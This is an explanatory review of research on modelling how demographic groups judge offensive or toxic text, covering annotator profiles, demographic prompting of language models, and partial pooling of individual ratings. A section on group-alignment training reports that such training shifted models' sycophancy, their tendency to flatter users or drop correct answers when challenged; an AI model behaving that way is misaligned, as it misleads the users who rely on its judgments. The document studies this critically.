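In the first test, the texts were new but the annotators had appeared in training. Adding the traits improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the ID number improved them much more, and adding both was no better than adding the ID number alone.

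The second test used annotators the model had never seen, so their ID numbers could not help. Giving the model their traits as well as the text made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to judge texts.

The researchers suspected that the traits had identified individual annotators in the first test. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. A model trained on the second description can learn that man's personal habits and apply them when the description appears again. To check, they compared annotators with unique profiles to those with the most common ones. The large gains were for unique profiles, with no consistent or substantial gain for common ones.

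When adding race and age makes a group-conditioned harm model more accurate, the model may have learned what one Black man in his sixties finds offensive rather than what Black men in their sixties generally find offensive. It would then predict that man's opinions for every other man who fits the description.

Shuffling alone might not reveal this problem. If each annotator keeps the same shuffled profile throughout, a rare profile still identifies one person, and the model can learn that person's habits. For models that use many traits at once, better checks are comparing predictions from traits with predictions from ID numbers, and testing on new annotators.

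*Beyond Demographics* mentions another possible reading, that people with rare combinations of traits may have had unusual experiences that really do affect their judgments. The test on new annotators can't settle this, because a model cannot learn a pattern from people it has no examples of. The offensiveness data was also small. The model learned from 183 annotators and was tested on 53 new ones, which is little evidence about combinations of four traits. But the sentiment task had 1,036 annotators for training, and traits did not help with new people there either.

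### A different conclusion from the same dataset

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (April 2026) also used the toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues and concluded that demographics contribute substantially. The researchers attribute the 2023 study's null result to its design. That study used one trait at a time, although a person's outlook may depend on a combination of traits, and it gave each annotator a separate output layer, which is hard to train on about 20 labels.

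Their own model replaces these layers with a list of numbers representing eight of each annotator's traits, including education, political ideology and race. It combines this list with a numerical representation of the text. During training, a method the researchers call socio-contrastive learning moves two annotators' lists closer together when the annotators give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. On toxicity, the model reached an F1 of 64.5 for the "toxic" label, compared with 54.3 for a model with a layer for each annotator and 48.6 for one that used only the text.

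The text-only model is a weak opponent, however. It learned from majority-vote labels, while the demographic model learned from individual labels, and the researchers tested both on individual labels. The comparison therefore changes the training target as well as the information about annotators. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the encoder, the pretrained network that turns the text into numbers:

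| Task | Encoder | Text only | Socio-contrastive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Sentence-BERT | 48.6 | 64.5 | 15.9 |
| Toxicity | BERT | 59.3 | 62.9 | 3.6 |
| Toxicity | RoBERTa | 61.3 | 64.5 | 3.2 |
| Hate speech | Sentence-BERT | 41.5 | 72.5 | 31.0 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 69.8 | 70.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa | 70.2 | 71.0 | 0.8 |

The main results use Sentence-BERT, which gave the demographic models their highest scores. Most of their advantage over the text-only model disappears with the other two encoders. On hate speech with RoBERTa, the text-only model outscored the two simpler demographic models (66.8 and 69.6). A text-only model trained on individual labels would be a fairer comparison and might narrow the gap further.

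The test also used new texts, but the paper's counts imply that about two-thirds of the annotators in the toxicity test had appeared in training, as had all but one of the 2,263 in the hate speech test. Many of these annotators probably had a unique combination of the eight traits, so the model could have used the traits to identify individuals.

The paper also measures which traits matter by looking at each annotator's 50 nearest neighbours in the learned representation. For toxicity, annotators shared an education level with their neighbours 2.9 times as often as chance would predict, but a sexual orientation only 1.2 times as often. This doesn't show that education matters more, because about 76% of randomly chosen pairs share a sexual orientation, which limits that ratio to about 1.3, while the education ratio could reach about 4. The representation is also built from the traits themselves,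 so people with similar traits would probably end up near each other even if their labels were random.

The differences between the three studies explain much of the conflict:

| | 2023 | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits in each model | One | Four | Eight |
| How the model uses them | A layer per group | Words in the input | A learned list of numbers |
| Main comparison | No groups; shuffled groups | Text only; ID numbers | Text only, from majority votes |
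| Test annotators | Known | Known, then new | Mostly known |
| Gain from traits | None | For known people only | Large to small, depending on the encoder |

The April paper's criticisms of the 2023 design are reasonable, but they do not apply to *Beyond Demographics*, which combined four traits, had no separate layers for annotators and still found almost no benefit for new annotators. Whether a model had already seen the annotators therefore probably explains the conflicting results better than a failure to combine traits does. This will remain uncertain until someone tests the socio-contrastive model on new annotators.

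The two toxicity samples share a source but must differ in more than their cut-offs for "toxic". The April project's lower cut-off should have given it a higher percentage of toxic labels than the 70% in the 2023 sample, but only about 43% of its labels were toxic.

### Small gains for new people

*When Does Demographic Information Help?*, from May 2026, provides a fairer test for new annotators. Its main dataset is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 11,143 annotators and also supplied the April paper's hate speech data. The researchers randomly split the corpus into training and test sets 1,400 times, with no comment or annotator in both. For each split, they compared a model that used demographics with one that didn't.

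The measure, AUC, is the percentage chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "hateful" label than to a randomly chosen "not hateful" one. An AUC of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect. In one example where real demographics helped, the AUC was 64.73 with the text alone, 64.54 with shuffled demographics added and 66.01 with real demographics added. In another, where they did not improve on the text alone, the AUC was 92.26 with the text alone, 91.91 with shuffled demographics and 92.25 with real ones. Real demographics can therefore carry some information that shuffled ones do not, but in the first example, adding them to the text meant the model ordered about one more pair in eighty correctly.

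Demographics improved predictions more when annotators mostly agreed in the training data but not in the test data. The researchers argue that consistent training labels make patterns easier to learn, and that ambiguous test comments leave more room for those patterns to improve predictions. The gains were also larger with more training data and when the same combinations of traits appeared in both sets. These are correlations across random splits of one dataset, and several of the conditions tend to occur together, so it isn't clear which cause the gains.

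The researchers then built a model that predicts from the text first and adjusts for demographics mainly when that prediction is uncertain. For new annotators, the model raised AUC by 0.16 or 0.32 points, depending on the underlying language model. On a second dataset, POPQUORN, where the test annotators also appeared in training, the gains were 2.27 and 4.16 points.

The researchers attribute the larger gains on POPQUORN partly to its many contested comments. On comments that everyone agreed about, the adjustment could make predictions worse. But larger gains would also be expected if the profiles were identifying individual people, as unique profiles did in *Beyond Demographics*, which took its offensiveness data from POPQUORN.

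### Predicting a group's rate instead

A group-conditioned harm model need not predict individuals. Its job may be to estimate what share of a group would object to a comment, and the October 2026 paper argues that demographics are more useful for this. Its authors describe each judgment as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the annotator's demographic profile shifts that view, and a personal remainder that demographics cannot explain. When a model predicts the average judgment of *n* people, its expected squared error is:

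(error in the predicted average)² + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of the personal remainder. This second term is large for one person and hides any improvement in the first, but personal differences largely cancel out in an average over many people.

The opening example shows how much this matters. A forecaster who ignores the groups predicts 52.5% for both and is off by 7.5 points each time. Knowing the group would remove that error but not the personal variation. Its share of the forecaster's total squared error grows with the number of people in the average:

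| People averaged per group | Share of squared error that knowing the group removes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 25 | 37% |
| 100 | 70% |

The difference between the groups is the same in every row. Knowing which group readers belong to can be valuable for estimating that group's rate, even when it is almost useless for guessing one reader's opinion.

The experiments in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics* partly confirm the argument. The researchers tested four trained language models on three datasets, with and without annotators' profiles. Profiles did not improve predictions for individuals. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both labels, was 58.3% without them and 58.0% with them. For groups, profiles reduced the mean squared error from 0.198 to 0.179, so the typical error in a group's rate fell from about 44 percentage points to about 42. Part of that error is noise from groups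 with only a few annotators per text, but the predictions were far from reliable with or without profiles.

Predictions for the whole population improved the most. Their squared error fell from 0.120 to 0.075 when models were given profiles and also had to reason about how the annotator's background might affect their reading. This is odd, because the population's average opinion should not depend on any one annotator's identity. The authors' explanation is that profiles make models less likely to assume agreement. For 37.1% of the texts, models without profiles estimated that fewer than 10% of people would object. With profiles and reasoning, that share fell to 25.6%, closer to the true figure of 16.8%.

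A simpler effect may also contribute. Without profiles, a trained model receives the same input for every annotator of a text and always picks its most likely answer, so it predicts that either 0% or 100% of them will object. Profiles make its answers vary, and when annotators are divided, almost any variation would bring the predicted share closer to the actual one, even if the model is wrong about who objects. Comparing real profiles with shuffled ones would help separate this effect from real knowledge about groups.

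Other results in the paper are better evidence that the models learned something about groups. When they reasoned about an annotator's background, they were better at identifying which groups tend to find texts more offensive than average. They were much less successful at predicting whether a group would react to a particular text more or less strongly than it usually does. Only untrained models that reasoned in this way did better than chance, and only by less than 4 percentage points. A harm model needs this ability in order to recognise that a comment which seems harmless to most people is an insult to one group.

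### Replacing demographics with attitudes or past judgments

To account for personal differences, a developer could ask annotators about their experiences and opinions instead of their identities. Fleisig and colleagues used both demographics and survey answers about life online to predict individual ratings, and reported a 22% improvement over their baseline. They concluded that such answers could reduce the need to collect demographics.

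Fleisig and colleagues' results differ from those of *Beyond Demographics* in one important way. Adding ID numbers to the text made their predictions worse, while adding demographics made them better. If a profile only substituted for an ID number, it should not have helped where ID numbers failed. But an ID number is arbitrary, so the model has to learn everything about it from one person's labels, whereas a written description lets it combine evidence from similar people. Fleisig and colleagues may therefore have found a real pattern. *Beyond Demographics* leaves the disagreement open and suggests that the datasets or architectures could explain it.

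*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses a person's earlier ratings to help predict new ones. Its best model, which also used survey answers and demographics, predicted new ratings substantially better than a model that used only the text. Demographics inferred from the survey answers worked about as well as the real ones, which suggests that the real ones added little information beyond the survey. The experiments did not include a model with only ID numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising individuals.

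*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang et al., 2024), a smaller experiment, compared annotators' attitudes directly with their demographics and found that attitudes related to the task mattered more. It used a single dataset with only 600 training examples, so the result needs repeating. The result is plausible, though, because someone's opinion about sexism is much closer to their judgment of a sexist joke than their age is.

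A person's past judgments are the predictor with the most consistent support. In *Beyond Demographics*, annotator IDs, which let a model learn from a person's earlier labels, were the most useful addition for known people. They also improved the model's estimates of how opinion divides on contested texts. The April 2026 paper cites work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a few labels per person on highly controversial texts were enough to beat a model that treated everyone alike. A platform could ask a new user to rate ten borderline comments and adjust their filter accordingly.

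Predicting from a person's past judgments would not help with people who have rated nothing. Earlier work by Deng and colleagues found that, for new annotators, models using ID numbers and labelling patterns did no better than models using the text alone. Past judgments are also not enough to answer a question about a group. To find out whether a filter fails Muslim users, a platform still needs to know which of the people who rated its comments are Muslim.

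### Can attitude profiles become stereotypes?

On Beeghly's broad definition, predicting by attitude can also be stereotyping. "People who worry about online abuse" is a group too, so predicting a person's judgment from membership in it raises the inference objection again. Suppose that 70% of worried people and 35% of an equally large group of unworried people find a comment harmful. This gap is more than twice as wide as the one between A and B, yet guessing by attitude would be right only 67.5% of the time, and attitude would explain about 12% of the variance.

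An attitude group can also be a proxy for a demographic one. If someone's race can be inferred from their survey answers, a model that isn't given their race may still treat them much as if it were. In that case, removing the demographic column limits what developers can see in the data more than it limits what the model can learn.

The respect objection still applies less to attitude profiles than to predictions from group identity. If a person says she finds sexist jokes harmless, a platform that uses her answer gives her own opinion some weight, which it would not do by using her gender. This advantage shrinks if the platform keeps using the answer after she has changed her mind, or treats her general opinion about jokes as her judgment of a particular one.

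A profile built from a person's past judgments is also less likely to encourage essentialism, as long as nobody turns it into a type of person. Calling people "insensitive users" instead of describing them as "users who rated these ten comments as harmless" suggests that a fixed character explains their ratings, and a moderator might then dismiss their complaints for that reason. The profile needs no such label, and the person can change it by rating more comments.

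## Does a language model told to judge as a group member give that group's view?

Demographic prompting, unlike training on annotators' own labels, produces a group's supposed judgment without asking anyone in the group, so the result may be a stereotype. In summer 2023, researchers told GPT-4 to speak as a person with impaired vision and asked what it thought about immigration. It answered that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border, although the question had nothing to do with eyesight.

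Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) report this answer in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They propose two reasons why models could give answers like it. One concerns who writes the text that mentions a group, and the other how models learn from text. The four models they tested are now several generations old, but studies from 2026 have tested newer models more strictly on real judgments of offensiveness.

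### Text about a group and text by its members

Misportrayal means presenting a group as outsiders imagine it instead of as its members describe themselves. Most web text does not record its author's identity. For example, a blind woman writing about immigration will usually not mention that she is blind. When a text does contain the words "a blind person", its author may well be sighted. A demographic prompt contains the same words, so it steers the model towards text about blind people, much of it by sighted authors.

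If this explanation is right, misportrayal should be worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. Wang and colleagues suggest this can happen when members rarely mention their identity, as with White Americans, who treat being White as the norm. They suggest it can also happen when outsiders often discuss a group, such as non-binary people or people with impaired vision.

Flattening means showing less variety of opinion within a group than its members have. Wang and colleagues trace it to the loss function, which penalises a model during training for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next. They argue that this rewards the most likely answer and discourages a wide range of acceptable ones. For instance, when asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described people ignoring their pronouns, whereas one non-binary participant explained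 that they use both "he" and "they".

The argument about flattening is incomplete, because the loss function also penalises overconfidence. Suppose 60% of the relevant texts call a joke harmful and 40% call it harmless. A model that gives "harmful" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, using natural logarithms. A model that gives it 95% has an average loss of 1.23, because it gives "harmless" a probability of only 5%. Learning to predict text should therefore teach a model to reproduce its variety.

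Later tuning is a more likely cause. *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, the September 2026 study that compares models' answers with the ratings of real groups, measured how evenly models spread their probability over five possible answers, from 0 (all on one answer) to 1 (the same amount on each). Base models, trained only to predict text, averaged 0.92. Instruction-tuned models, trained further to respond to requests, averaged 0.27. The difference suggests that most of the narrowing happens after models have learned to predict text, though a nearly even spread doesn't prove that base models have learned how opinion divides. All four of the models from 2023 had gone through some tuning for conversation.

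Another reason Wang and colleagues object to misportrayal is that outsiders have long spoken for marginalised groups. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, have pressed for medical treatment when many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have also used blindfolded sighted people to stand in for blind people, who move through the world differently. A model whose answers resemble an outsider's imitation of a group would continue this practice.

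### Members, imitators and four models from 2023

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues collected answers from both members and outsiders for 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. For each identity, they recruited 100 Americans who had it and 100 who did not but answered as if they did, 3,200 participants in total. They also collected 100 answers per identity from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B.

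The answers were free text, so the researchers used six measures of similarity. For one, they turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked whether a model's answer was closer to the nearest answer from a member or the nearest from an imitator. For others, they compared the answers' wording, or ratings of the answers on a five-point scale.

| Type of question | Example | Closer to imitators than to members? | Less varied than members? |
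|---|---|---|---|
| About the identity | What is it like to be a woman in American society today? | For some identities | Yes |
| Political opinion | What are your thoughts on immigration? | For some identities | Yes |
| Labelling or rewriting | Is this message toxic, and why? | No | Yes |

On the first type of question, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The political questions gave 48 comparisons for each identity. On these, the models were closer to the imitators in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and members of Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. Misportrayal was therefore common for particular groups but far from universal.

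Some participants seem to have used a chatbot to write their answers, which complicates the result for women. One of the researchers read several sets of answers and estimated that 8 of the 100 people imitating women had done so, compared with none of the 100 women. The researchers found no reliable way to filter out these answers. Chatbot answers among the imitators would make the models look more like imitators than they really were, but eight in a hundred could explain only part of the effect.

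The labelling tasks are the closest to what a harm model does, and they showed no misportrayal. In one, which compared racial groups, participants explained whether three messages were toxic: a vulgar one about a girlfriend's family, one in African American English, and "I don't get government benefits just for being white". In the other, which compared genders, participants rewrote complaints in a positive way.

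This result is weaker evidence for demographic prompting than it appears, because members and imitators differed least on these tasks. If Black participants and the people imitating them explain a message similarly, no model's answers can be clearly closer to one group's than to the other's. The models' answers could also be far from both. And three messages are too few to represent the comments a moderator sees.

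Flattening appeared on all the questions, including the toxicity task. Across 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. Even a model that predicts a group's typical label correctly may therefore leave out the views of members who disagree.

### Names, temperature and horoscopes

Wang and colleagues tried to fix both problems without retraining the models. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced the label "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because a writer's name appears next to their own text more often than a label for their race does. On the questions about identity and politics, this often brought the answers closer to those of Black men and women, but a gap remained. Exceptions included Black men on Llama-2, and names helped less for White men and women. Names also cannot indicate that someone is blind or non-binary,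 so this method cannot be used for two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

The researchers tried to reduce flattening by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often. At the default of 1.0, GPT-4's answers were less varied than people's. At 1.4, its wording was more varied than theirs, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. Its answers were still less varied on the three measures based on meaning or ratings, so the added randomness did not supply the missing opinions.

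Some developers use identities in prompts only to get a wide range of ideas, such as harms a new app might cause. The researchers compared demographic prompts with political leanings, personality types, astrological signs and random personas, such as someone who owns a cat named George. All four models could give their widest range of answers without prompts about race, gender, age or disability, and random personas gave the widest range on three of them.

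Wang and colleagues prefer alternatives such as astrological signs because, like Lin, they think demographic prompts can make identities seem rigid and innate. GPT-4's answers as a Black woman included "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", while its answers as a White man included "Hey buddy". But astrological signs can't replace race when a platform wants to know whether Black readers would find a comment harmful.

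### Which groups gain from a demographic prompt?

Wang and colleagues found the least harm in labelling, so they concluded that demographic prompts could sometimes be acceptable there, such as when a dataset would cost too much to label by hand. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested labelling on a much larger scale and found the opposite pattern, with the greatest damage when labelling offensiveness.

The researchers used 43,402 ratings by 971 annotators, who judged how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were, or how intimate tweets were. They tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a text, either alone or with a profile that listed one or two traits, such as "Black" or "Black woman". They recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the five possible ratings, rather than a single answer.

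One comment in the data attacks politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four women rated it, and the table compares their ratings with those of Llama 3.1 70B:

| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model without a profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Model told to answer as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

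To score the model, the researchers calculated the Earth Mover's Distance, or EMD. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one row into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. On a five-point scale the largest possible distance is 4, so the similarity score is:

s = 1 − EMD/4

Without a profile, the model is 1.45 steps away from the women's ratings, which gives a score of about 0.64. With the profile, it is 1.30 steps away and scores about 0.67. The score improves slightly even though the model goes from a wrong middling verdict to near-certainty that women do not mind the comment, which one of the four women had found very offensive.

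Across all texts, profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they improved five, worsened five and left two unchanged, so the average effect was close to zero. Profiles moved the instruction-tuned models' judgments closer to those of White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high school education, but further from those of Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees.

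When an instruction-tuned model rated offensiveness, telling it to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of its probability one step further from their ratings. The drop was 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women, the largest in the study. The more specific identity therefore lowered similarity more than either broader one did.

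Even without a profile, every instruction-tuned model's judgments were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black annotators when the researchers combined the three tasks. The models' judgments were about equally close to those of men and women.

Larger models matched annotators better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones. The results also didn't depend on one prompt wording. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own identity, the average effect became negative for all 16 groups they checked in instruction-tuned models and stayed positive for all 16 in base models. The losses in instruction-tuned models and the gains in matching base models suggest that instruction tuning is responsible, but the experiment doesn't identify which part of the tuning.

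### Inventing differences where groups agree

Besides flattening a group by making its members look too similar, a demographic prompt can make two groups look too different, even when their members agree. The same study compared how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the overall average with how far models' ratings shifted when they were given that group's profile. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's average rating was only 0.003 above the overall average, but instruction-tuned models raised their ratings by 0.039 when told to answer as a woman.

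Asian annotators rated the politeness of emails 0.027 below average, but the instruction-tuned models rated it 0.029 higher when told to answer as Asian annotators.

Some of this movement may be a general reaction to having a profile at all. Subtracting one group's figure from another's removes any push that both profiles share and leaves the difference that the model attributes to the groups. For offensiveness, the study's figures give these gaps:

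| Gap in average rating | Annotators | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.075 |
| Asian minus White | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | 0.043 | 0.018 |

Instruction-tuned models exaggerated the gap between Black and White annotators by about half and produced a gap between women and men that the real annotators didn't show. Base models came close to the real gap between Black and White annotators, but they exaggerated the one between Asian and White annotators and produced a smaller false gap between women and men.

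Models can also invent a connection in the other direction, from personality to identity. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers asked models to write fictional people with given personality traits. When the researchers set psychoticism to its maximum, several models made markedly more of the characters LGBTQ+ or non-binary.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on representing human disagreement, argue that tests must distinguish a model that reacts to a prompt from one that reacts correctly. For a group *g*, they suggest calculating:

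Δ = D(no prompt, group's answers) − D(prompt for *g*, group's answers)

D is any measure of the distance between two distributions, such as the EMD. A positive Δ means the prompt moved the model towards the group. They also recommend rewording the prompt to see if the result holds, and including questions on which groups barely differ. A faithful model's answers to those questions should change little.

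Δ can mislead without those extra questions. Suppose the average annotator rates a comment 0.40 and Black annotators rate it 0.45, while a model without a profile is too severe in general and gives 0.50. If a Black profile raises the model's rating by 0.05, the model has exactly reproduced the difference between Black annotators and the average annotator. But its new rating of 0.55 is 0.10 away from Black annotators' rating instead of 0.05, so Δ is negative.

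A similar effect probably contributed to the results for Black annotators in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, because the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings tended to shift upward, away from human ratings. Part of the 0.074 loss may therefore come from models that were already too severe. That severity does not explain the gender gap the models produced, since the human ratings had no such gap.

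A profile can also make a model more accurate without making it reflect the group's view. Models without a profile rated the politeness of emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Adding a profile tended to raise the ratings, which made most models more accurate, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which that group actually differed from the average.

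A better test would therefore measure gaps between groups as well as distances from each group:

1. Find texts on which two groups give nearly the same ratings, and others on which they clearly differ.
2. Get the model's ratings for each group, using several wordings of the prompt.
3. Compare the gap between the model's two sets of ratings with the gap between the annotators' ratings.

The test needs texts where the groups disagree as well as texts where they agree, because a model that ignores the prompt would do perfectly on the texts where they agree. Identifying texts where the groups agree also takes many annotators. If half of each group objects to a comment, ruling out a difference of more than 10 percentage points takes about 190 annotators from each group. The comment about politicians had ratings from four women and four men. Researchers can average over many comments instead, as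 they did here, but then a model that overstates women's severity on some comments and understates it on others may appear accurate.

Wu and Bodhwani give a related warning about averaging over groups. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a proposal. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong about both groups but still gets the support in the whole population, 50%, exactly right.

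### When longer descriptions lower agreement

Someone who finds "a woman" too crude a description might add her age, race, religion and politics to the prompt. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (July 2026), Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim tested every combination of the traits in five datasets on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For toxicity, they used Kumar and colleagues' ratings and eight traits, which make 255 possible combinations.

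They measured agreement with annotators by weighted kappa. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the weighting penalises a model more for missing by several points on the scale than for missing by one. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three traits:

| Model | Best description | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | LGBTQ status and political affiliation | 0.323 |
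| Llama-3.2-3B | LGBTQ status and race | 0.299 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Age, LGBTQ status and importance of religion | 0.294 |
| Gemma3-12B | Importance of religion | 0.271 |

Mistral's kappa without any traits was 0.276, so the best description added almost five points. The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, did best with no description. Giving all eight traits was never best, and for most models it caused a statistically significant drop.

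Part of this pattern arises because the researchers reported the best score for each number of traits. Eight traits form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the small sets had many more chances to score well by luck. But luck alone would favour sets of four, since there are 70 of them, and no model did best with four traits. The significant drops with all eight traits also suggest that the problem is real. It may be worse for people with unusual combinations of traits, since *The Personality Trap* cites earlier work in which bias grew when a persona combined traits that rarely occur together in surveys.

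Offensiveness was again harder to judge than toxicity. Adding the annotator's age lowered Gemma's kappa from 0.248 to 0.152 and Llama's from 0.186 to 0.131. Race was the only trait that sometimes helped, raising Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256.

This result and the finding that racial profiles make models worse at matching Black annotators could both be true, because kappa here covers all annotators together. If most annotators are White and the profile improves agreement with them, overall kappa can rise while agreement with Black annotators falls. The July study did not report agreement separately for each group, so it cannot show whether this happened.

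Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that a trait helps when the subgroups it creates, such as men and women, treat the same words as signs of toxicity or offence. They call this directional coherence. To measure it, they trained a simple classifier that learned a weight for each word in each subgroup, then correlated the subgroups' weights for the 200 most influential words.

The correlation was 0.25 for race on toxicity, and race was one of the traits that helped. It was −0.18 for gender on offensiveness, where gender did not help. But on offensiveness, age had a higher correlation than race (0.14 against 0.06), even though age lowered agreement and race sometimes raised it. The researchers treat directional coherence as a diagnostic, not an established cause. Extra detail in a prompt can reduce accuracy, so each added trait needs testing against annotators' ratings.

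### Training a model towards a group's opinions

Developers who find prompts too weak can train the model on the group's opinions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether this training also changes the model's sycophancy, which is its tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

They started from American survey questions and identified the most common answer in each of 13 groups, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes. A language model rewrote the questions as conversation and wrote replies that argued for each answer. The researchers then adapted four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to each group in three ways:

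- **Prompting** names the group in the instructions.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to produce replies that argue for the group's most common answer.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the model to make those replies more probable than replies that argue for other answers.

This gave 156 adapted versions. On test questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models chose the target group's answer 29.1% of the time. Prompting raised this only to 30.2%, while fine-tuning raised it to 37.7% and DPO to 40.6%.

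The same amount of training helped some groups more than others. DPO made the models match every group better. The original models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and DPO roughly doubled that gap. The match improved about three times as much for women as for men, so the models went from matching men better to matching women better.

To look for side effects, the researchers tested the models on material that did not reveal the user's identity. One test used Reddit posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly and were told by the community that they had. DPO towards Republican opinions made all four models less likely to affirm the poster, and DPO towards Democratic opinions made three of the four more likely to. In another test, the user challenged the model's answer to a factual question. After DPO towards Democratic opinions, all four models abandoned fewer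 correct answers.

These changes often went in opposite directions within the same model, so averaging all seven measures of sycophancy hid much of the change. Nine of the 52 DPO versions barely changed on average, even though at least one measure had shifted by more than a standard deviation.

Zhao and colleagues caution that some of the changes may not be sycophancy. A model that has learned a group's views about family duty may judge a quarrel between relatives differently because of those views. The researchers also trained each version only once, so random variation in training could explain some of the differences between groups.

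The study did not include judgments of harm. Its results matter most for a platform that would use one model both to judge comments and to discuss its decisions with users, because training the model to judge as a group does could also change how it responds when a user objects. The training method also rewards only the group's most common answer and rejects all others, even one that a large minority chose, so a harm model trained on such data would treat dissenting members' judgments as errors.

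### Pilot studies and distressing texts

Wang and colleagues accept that researchers may want to use demographic prompts to supplement human participants, as in a pilot study, or when recruiting people would cost too much or expose them to distressing material.

Using a model in place of group members is easiest to justify in a pilot study. A team designing a survey about abusive comments could ask a model to answer as several kinds of people and find that one question is ambiguous. Fixing that question does little harm even if the model's answers are stereotyped, because real participants can still correct the picture later. The danger is that the team will rely on the pilot instead of surveying people. Wang and colleagues cite the legal scholar Geddes, who warns that letting people decide for themselves will seem inefficient once their decisions are easy to predict. They add that simulated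 samples can inflate a study's statistical power because they are so easy to enlarge. Ten thousand answers from a model told to be Muslim would give a very narrow confidence interval around the model's average answer, which may not be close to what Muslims think.

Cost is a weaker reason to prompt a model instead of recruiting annotators, because deciding by cost would protect small groups least. Recruiting enough Black women to rate thousands of comments is expensive, but prompts reproduced their judgments worst in the September study. Its researchers say that prompting should not replace recruiting annotators from the groups of interest.

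The most serious reason to use a model in place of group members is to spare them distress, since annotators from a target group may have to read hundreds of insults aimed at them. But the texts that would distress them most are about offence, where *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found the largest losses. A team could reduce the burden and still have group members label the texts. For example, it could use a model without any group profile to remove duplicates and obvious spam, warn annotators about what remains, and let each person limit how much they read.

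## What happens to members who disagree with their group?

When group members label the texts themselves, a harm model no longer depends on outsiders' ideas about them, but members disagree with one another. Suppose 70% of Muslim annotators find a comment harmful and 30%, the dissenters, find it harmless. The dataset contains everybody's labels, but the dissenters' view can still be lost when a model estimates what one of them thinks, or when somebody combines many judgments into a verdict for the group.

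### Pulling a person towards the group's average

A handful of ratings is weak evidence about what a person thinks. A developer could rely on those ratings alone or use the group's average instead. Partial pooling mixes the two:

estimate = w × own mean + (1 − w) × group mean, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of texts the person has rated, and k is the number of ratings at which the person and the group count equally. The value of k is the variance of one person's ratings divided by the variance between members' true averages.

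Imagine a Muslim woman whose ratings average 1 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful), while Muslims in the data average 3 on the same texts. With k = 12, the estimate of her average depends on how many texts she has rated:

| Texts rated | Weight on her own ratings | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 12 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 36 | 75% | 1.5 |

If a platform hides comments with an estimate of 2 or above, it will keep hiding comments she considers mild until she has rated more than 12 texts. Annotators in the toxicity data that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023 rated about 22 texts each. After that many ratings, her estimate would be 1.7.

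Developers accept this distortion because partial pooling is more accurate for most people. If each person's ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the mean of one person's four ratings has an expected squared error of 0.25. Partial pooling cuts that error to about a quarter of its size, or 0.06, on average across the group. For this woman, whose true average is two points below the group's, it raises the error about ninefold, to 2.27.

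The pull toward the group mean is strongest when dissenters are rare. In this example, k = 12 fits a group in which about 2% of members rate texts two points lower than everyone else. If 30% did so, k would be about 1.2, and four ratings would give a dissenter's own mean a weight of 77%.

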